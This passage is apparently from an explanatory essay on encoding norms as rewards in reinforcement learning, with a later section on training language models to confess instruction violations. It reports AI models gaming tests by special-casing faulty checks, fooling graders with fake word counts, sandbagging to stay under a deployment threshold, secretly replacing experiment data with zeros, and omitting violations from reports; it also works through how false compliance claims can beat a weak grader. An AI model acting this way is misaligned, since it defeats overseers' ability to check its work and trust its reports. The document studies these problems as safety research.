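while an agent that never breaks anything earns 0. This is a worse fault than the merchant's habit of prolonging its runs to collect rewards for compliance, because here the agent violates the primary obligation on purpose. A penalty of more than 1.8 for causing damage would cancel the profit, provided the agent gains nothing else from the damage.

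The alternative is to charge the agent d for every step that ends with damage outstanding. Waiting one step then costs d + 9 in place of 10, so it is better to repair now if d is above 1. Never repairing costs

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d

which is also more than 10 exactly when d is above 1. For a repair that costs C, the charge has to exceed (1 − γ)C. The table gives the total discounted cost with no charge and with d = 2.

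| Time of repair | No charge | Charge of 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Step 10 | 3.49 | 16.51 |
| Step 100 | 0.0003 | 19.9997 |
| Never | 0 | 20 |

The charge requires a record of violations. One bit is enough for the formula above, because a single repair satisfies it for all earlier damage. If each breakage needs its own repair, the record has to be a count, as with the coins.

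The charge also changes the norm. Under the formula, repairs at step 0 and step 100 comply equally well, but in the last column the repair at step 100 is penalized almost as heavily as no repair. This gives the agent an incentive to hurry even when waiting is sensible. Suppose a repair loses 10 units of reward now but only 2 once the agent has waited five steps. With d = 2 the agent waits and loses about 9.4 in total, but with d = 3 waiting would lose about 13.5, so it repairs immediately. With d = 2, the agent also never makes a repair that loses more than 20, although the norm has no such exception.

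### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that a better-designed reward cannot always avoid these faults if it is discounted. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions, starting state and labels, but not the transition probabilities, and must fix the reward and discount factor in advance. The reward succeeds if, whatever the probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under it also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. For the formula "eventually b", they construct an environment in which no discounted reward succeeds, even one that depends on the entire history.

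If the damage has already happened and nothing else can break, the duty to repair it is "eventually repair", so the theorem applies. The counterexample has four states and can be retold as a choice between two repairers. The fast one either finishes at once or ruins the object for good. The slow one has some fixed chance of finishing at each step.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, the fast repairer always succeeds and the slow one never finishes, so a correct reward must give the fast one a higher value by some margin. In the second, the fast repairer has a small chance of ruining the object, and the slow one has a tiny chance of finishing at each step. The slow repairer is now the right choice, because it eventually finishes with probability 1. But with discounting, everything after a certain step adds almost nothing to the value, and the slow repairer will almost certainly not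 have finished by then. The values of the two choices are therefore hardly different from those in the first case, and the fast repairer still has the higher value.

For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 when the repair is complete. A fast repairer that fails once in a hundred times is worth 0.99. A slow one that finishes with probability 0.001 at each step is worth only about 0.01 with γ = 0.9. Raising γ to 0.99999 increases this to 0.9901, just above the fast repairer's value. But if the slow repairer's chance is one in 100,000 per step, its value falls to 0.50, and the agent again wrongly chooses the fast one. For any γ below 1, some repairer is slow enough to cause this error.

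Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers "always" formulas. The difficulty is that a tiny change in the environment can shift the probability of satisfying a formula from 1 to 0. A machine that never breaks satisfies "always working", while one that breaks with probability one in a billion at each step will almost surely violate it in an infinite run. Discounted values differ only slightly between the two machines.

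### What finitely many trials can teach

An agent could try to learn the unknown transition probabilities from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when this comes with a guarantee. They call a formula learnable if some algorithm, using a limited number of samples, finds with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow with the numbers of states and actions and with the precision demanded, but may not depend on the transition probabilities.

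They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it. "The window is intact for the next two steps" is finitary. "Eventually repair" and "never cause damage" are not, so neither the duty to repair nor the primary obligation is learnable in this sense.

The counterexample consists of two environments that differ only in the effects of two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads with probability p to a trap from which there is no escape. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. In both, nothing happens with probability 1 − p. Until the agent has seen either the goal or the trap, it can't tell which environment it is in. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up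 to 1, so no policy can be nearly perfect in both. The agent therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is 161 samples if p is one in a hundred and about 16,000 if p is one in ten thousand. As p approaches zero the number grows without limit, so no fixed number of samples is enough. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state, so better exploration doesn't help.

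To extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a run whose verdict can always change. For the duty to repair, an obvious example is a run in which damage stays unrepaired forever. This run violates the norm, but a repair at any point would make it compliant. They place this run and its alternative in the two environments, and the same bound follows.

Conversely, if a formula is finitary, the designer can add its progress to the state and use an ordinary reward over a fixed number of steps. Algorithms with guarantees already exist for this kind of problem.

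Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a good policy kept rising as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001. A guarantee is still possible if the algorithm is given more information about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. Research on restricted environments continues, for example in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026).

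### Automata for infinite runs

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a run when the run ends, so infinite runs need a different rule. A *Büchi automaton* accepts a run if the run makes certain *accepting* transitions infinitely often. The automaton for the duty to repair has two states, Clear and Owing. Damage moves it to Owing, a repair moves it back to Clear, and every transition that ends in Clear is accepting. If the agent never repairs some damage, the automaton stays in Owing, so the run makes only finitely many accepting transitions and the automaton rejects it.

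Giving the agent a point for each accepting step can fail, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) show in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The norm requires only that accepting steps keep occurring, but the average reward depends on how often they occur. Suppose a reliable agent repairs everything but spends half its time in Owing. A reckless agent stays in Clear for ever with probability 0.9, but otherwise does damage at the start that nobody can repair. The reckless agent's average reward is 0.9 and the reliable agent's is 0.5, although only the reliable agent is certain to comply.

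Hahn and colleagues therefore add a final state. After each accepting step, the run moves there with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward for arriving. The reliable agent arrives with probability 1, however rarely it is in Clear. An agent that makes k accepting steps and then fails for good still arrives with probability 1 − ζᵏ, so it can earn a reward it does not deserve. For k = 50, this probability is about 0.39 with ζ = 0.99 and 0.005 with ζ = 0.9999.

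They prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the probability of arriving also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise the threshold depends on the environment. In one test, an agent could take a path with many accepting steps that ended in permanent failure, or a path with none until it reached permanent success. Q-learning gave the two paths equal values when ζ was low, and found the successful one only when ζ was close to 1.

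This method keeps the norm only if the designer doesn't discount the final reward. Reaching the final state is itself an "eventually" goal, so discounting its reward would bring back the problem with the slow repairer.

A designer who knows the environment can still use discounting with a factor close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Alper Bozkurt and others that rewards accepting states and uses one discount factor there and a higher one elsewhere. Above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities, its optimal policies are also optimal for the formula. In that environment, the best policy under these rewards is therefore the right one for the norm, but the rewards may still rank the other policies wrongly.

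A high discount factor leads to repair only if the reward is suitable. If the reward contains only a penalty for repairing, never repairing is the best policy even with γ = 0.99999. Learning algorithms also tend to become slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

### Averages in place of discounts

Another remedy is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. The penalty of 10 for a single repair then doesn't affect the average, since 10 divided by an ever-growing number of steps approaches zero, and the agent gains nothing by delaying the repair. If the agent also receives a penalty d at each step while damage is outstanding, its average reward is −d if it never repairs the damage and 0 if it does, whether at step 1 or step 1,000,000. For a single breakage, any d above zero therefore makes eventual repair optimal, whatever the repair penalty, without favouring an earlier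 repair over a later one.

The violation record is still necessary. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for average rewards, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then waits forever has the same average reward as one that only waits, because a single trip doesn't affect the average. So if the state doesn't record whether the car has been to the station, no Markovian reward can make the right policies optimal without also making the wrong one optimal. The same problem arises with a single repair that leaves no trace in the state.

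If damage keeps occurring, the average runs into the earlier problem with the reliable and the reckless agent. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels can handle "infinitely often b" correctly in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for particular states and actions could. The 2024 paper proves that it can, for every LTL formula and without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Roughly, the paper's machine gives a full reward only if the agent eventually settles into a fixed routine that satisfies the formula forever. An agent that repairs damage every hundred steps can therefore earn as much as one that repairs it every two steps.

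This translation preserves the norm. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. The theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that the algorithm can never guarantee that its current policy is good.

These methods usually let the agent restart from the beginning many times, which is unrealistic for an agent that has to live with the damage it causes. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning in a single unending run. The method assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes irreparable damage, and that a compliant run stays compliant when any finite beginning is added to it. The formula G(damage → F repair) fails the second condition, because a run with no damage and no repairs is compliant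 until damage is added at its start. The designer can instead label the states in which no damage is outstanding and require the agent to be in such a state infinitely often.

Under these assumptions, either some policy complies with probability 1 or every policy fails with probability 1, so the agent can't trade a risk of permanent failure for more frequent compliance. The designer can reward accepting steps directly. The agent may also reset the automaton, but only at a large penalty. Kazemi and colleagues compared this method with two older ones, including that of Hahn and colleagues, without restarts. They tried 200 random settings for each method in each environment. Some settings of the new method led to full compliance in every environment, but in many environments no setting of the older methods worked.

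Postponement returns if the agent also has a job to do. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs but always causes some damage, and each repair takes two steps without earnings. If it repairs the damage after every k productive steps, its average reward is

k / (k + 2)

which is 0.9 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198. The average improves with every increase in k. An agent with unlimited memory can do even better by making each delay longer than the last. It repairs all its damage eventually, and its average reward approaches 1, as if it never stopped to repair anything. Kazemi and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the best policy may need infinite memory. Their method can get as close to the best average as the designer wants with finite memory, by requiring the agent at random moments to make an accepting step before it can go on earning normally.

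The norm is at fault here, because an agent whose delays grow forever still does exactly what "eventually" requires, though few people who are owed a repair would accept such delays.

### Adding a deadline

Adding a deadline changes the norm, but probably brings it closer to what the people who wrote it meant. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a logic that has a version of "until" with a step limit, which can express "repair within 100 steps". A repair at step 101 then violates the norm, and an automaton can detect this and trigger a penalty, as it did for the late data-breach notice.

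With γ = 0.9, the agent still gains by waiting, but only until the last permitted step. At that step, repairing gives a reward of −10, while not repairing leads to a penalty M one step later, which is discounted to 0.9M. The agent therefore repairs the damage if M is above about 11.1. The length of the deadline doesn't change this threshold, because a longer wait discounts the repair and the penalty by the same factor. The length does matter if the repair needs preparation that carries a large negative reward long before the deadline, because the penalty is then discounted over many more steps than the preparation. An agent that always waits until the last step will also miss the deadline whenever something unexpected prevents the repair on that step.

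A deadline for each repair doesn't make the whole norm learnable in the sense of Yang and colleagues. "Always, if there is damage, repair it within 100 steps" still applies to an infinite run, and the agent could violate it for the first time after a million steps. To make it finitary, and so learnable, the designer also has to limit how long the norm applies, for example by covering only damage caused in the agent's first 10,000 steps.

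## The language model that must report its own violation

A conversation with a language model ends, so the model can't forever put off a duty that arises in it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with one such duty. The model had to follow its instructions, and if it didn't, it had to say so in a report at the end, which OpenAI calls a *confession*.

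Treating the model's report as a contrary-to-duty obligation is an interpretation, since OpenAI doesn't present it that way, but the structure is close to Chisholm's story. The model ought to follow the instructions. If it does, it ought to report that it did, and if it doesn't, it ought to report that it didn't. A model that breaks an instruction and claims to have followed it is like the man who stays at home and tells his neighbours he is coming.

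### An answer and a report

The model first answers the user as usual. The developer then requests the report through a system message. In the report, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

The reward for the answer combines many criteria, such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model grades the report for honesty alone. An honest admission raises the report's reward without changing the answer's reward.

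In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't easily count the words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which may convince a careless grader. In its report, it admits that it did not follow the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on tasks unlike those in training, designed to make it scheme, cheat, break instructions or invent facts. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because this is the probability of both events together, the share of violations that went unreported is higher. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to report about one violation in eleven.

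According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The reports changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to list the behaviour as a failure to meet a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. This change could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty, since confusion caused most of the errors.

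Reports got worse on one test, which involved *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold.

### Reporting only when asked

OpenAI's method always includes a request for the report, and without one, models may not disclose a violation. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that a program could pass only by cheating. The models cheated 55 times in the main experiments, each time by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. They disclosed this all 55 times when Ghosh asked for a final report. But during the task, the two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, mostly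 wrote no visible text, and what they did write mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

In a case described on Anthropic's research blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced data the experiment needed with zeros. It disclosed this only when asked directly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on simulated office work that they could finish only by breaking a rule, and found that the models' final reports often left out the violation.

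A duty to report when asked is therefore weaker than a duty to report whenever a violation occurs. A developer can remove much of the difference by asking after every task, but only if the model still has access to what it did.

### The transcript as the state

If a language model is described as a decision process, the state is usually the whole text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). When the model begins its report, the state contains the user's instructions and the model's answer, which together determine whether the answer broke an instruction. A reward for the finished report is therefore Markovian.

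The telephone problem disappears because "the model complied" and "the model didn't comply" are different states. As with the coins, a reward can in principle express any ranking if there is a maximum length, but the number of states makes this difficult. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so a neural network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them.

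The memory problem returns when relevant facts are missing from the text. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's file early in a long task. To save space, it later replaces the first part of the transcript with a summary that reads "cleaned up the workspace". The remaining text could be identical if the agent had deleted only its own temporary files. A reward based on that text must treat the two cases alike. Even if the grader keeps the full transcript, the agent can't make its report depend on a deletion that no longer appears in its own text.

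Some actions also have effects that never appear in the text. A command may print only "done" after deleting a mailbox that the company must keep for a lawsuit. Lee and colleagues therefore identify violations from the tools' logs and the state of the server afterwards, and ignore what the agent writes. Ghosh records every command in a signed log that the agent can't reach.

The third case is memory shared between sessions. If an agent breaks a rule on Monday and a user asks about it in a new conversation on Tuesday, the new transcript doesn't include the violation unless the agent retrieves a record of it. An agent that writes its own memories or summaries can leave the violation out. For the same reason, the library keeps the borrower's account itself instead of relying on the borrower's notes.

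### The grader must be able to detect the violation

A complete transcript contains the evidence of a violation, but the grader may not recognise it. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission, and q the probability that it accepts a false claim of compliance. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, admitting the violation is better when

a > q

Barak and colleagues argue that this will often hold even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Faking is then the better strategy for the answer. In the report, a false claim of compliance might also succeed half the time. But the model can instead show how it cheated, which the grader can check more easily than it could search the whole program for faults. Honesty is the better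 strategy for the report if the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time.

The test used the word-count task, with the same weak grader for answers and confessions. During training, the model increasingly fooled the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

Subtle violations are harder. A commenter on the post considers a grader with a 0.1% chance of noticing a violation that the model doesn't mention and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation. Then q is 0.999 and a is only 0.95, so it is better to confess a few trivial faults and omit the serious one. Barak and colleagues reply that they are exploring graders with more computing power and imposing a heavy penalty for omissions. If the grader subtracts M whenever it catches an omission, honesty is better when

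0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001M

so M must be above 49. If the chance of detection were one in a million, M would have to be almost 50,000, and if it were zero, no penalty would help. A reward can't enforce a duty to report violations that its grader never detects, because a false claim of compliance then earns as much as a true one.

The grader in OpenAI's experiment also doesn't see the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues say that including it didn't seem to help much, and that they want confessions to work even if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable. But this limits which duties the reward can express. Suppose two models give the same wrong answers on a test, one on purpose and one by mistake. If the grader sees only the answers, it must grade the report "I failed deliberately" the same in both cases. The reward can't depend on why the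 model failed, even though the reason is part of the model's state. This may be part of the trouble with the sandbagging test. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why. One way to test for the motive is to run the same task without the threat and see whether the score rises.

Larger rewards for admissions might also produce false ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether given programs were correct. This task differs from reporting one's own conduct but involves a similar choice. The verdict "correct", which no test can confirm, earned b. The verdict "buggy" earned r if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds such an input with probability p, calling a buggy program buggy earns more on average when pr is greater than b. In every run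 where pr exceeded b, the model did not collapse into calling buggy programs correct. But when pr was three times b, the training also led two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy, although that verdict could earn nothing for a correct program.

If a grader can reliably find violations by itself, the designer can penalise them directly. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a monitor that reads a coding model's internal states. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. Confessions are most useful where a grader would probably miss a violation but can confirm it once the model reports it.

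### Keeping the report from rewarding the violation

Rewarding the model for admitting violations could give it a reason to commit them, just as rewarding an agent for repairs gave it a reason to cause damage. Penalising admitted violations could give the model a reason to lie. The table compares these designs with OpenAI's, using invented rewards and assuming a grader that recognises every false report. A compliant answer earns 6 and a violating one earns 5.

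| Run | One total, bonus of 3 for an admission | One total, penalty of 3 for an admission | Separate rewards for answer and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies and says so | 6 | 6 | 6 and 1 |
| Violates and admits it | 8 | 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Violates and denies it | 5 | 5 | 5 and 0 |

With the bonus, the best plan is to violate an instruction and admit it. With the penalty, compliance is best, but a model that has already violated an instruction does better by denying that it did. With separate rewards, the model has a reason to comply when it writes the answer and to be honest when it writes the report.

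Ordinarily, a reward for the report would also reinforce the answer before it. OpenAI avoids this by applying the report's reward only to the report. This has the same effect on the return as setting the discount factor to 0 between the answer and the report. The merchant also had a separate penalty for each norm, but all the penalties counted towards the same return.

Because of the separation, the later reward no longer counts toward the return from the start of the conversation, so a violation has the same return there whether the model reports it honestly or falsely. The rewards rank the two reports correctly only from the state in which the model has already given its answer. That is enough to train the second duty but does not help train the first. If cheating raised the answer's reward from 5 to 8 in the table, the best strategy would be to cheat and then confess. Barak and colleagues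 compare the method to an anonymous tip line whose callers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained. Since the model loses nothing by confessing, the designer has to discourage violations by other means. In Ghosh's experiments, adding an instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1.

Even with separate rewards, confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes. In that paper's method, the honest reporting is instead handled by a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model writes its answer.

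In an earlier technique, the model learns the violation and the admission together. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In half of them, the model gave a false answer to a factual question and then admitted it. The habit of admitting errors carried over to much harder cases, in which the model had a secret objective and was told to conceal it. But the model had also practised giving false answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a version of this method on questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly. The fine-tuned model got 48% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original model on a retest.

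When the training dialogues used GPT-4.1's own mistakes instead of false answers from elsewhere, the error rate was only 11%, but the model then became much less likely to admit errors when instructed to conceal them. Chaurasia and colleagues tested only one model, mostly with a single training run for each variant, and could not explain the difference. OpenAI's method rewards reports on whatever answers the model gives, so it teaches admissions without teaching false answers.
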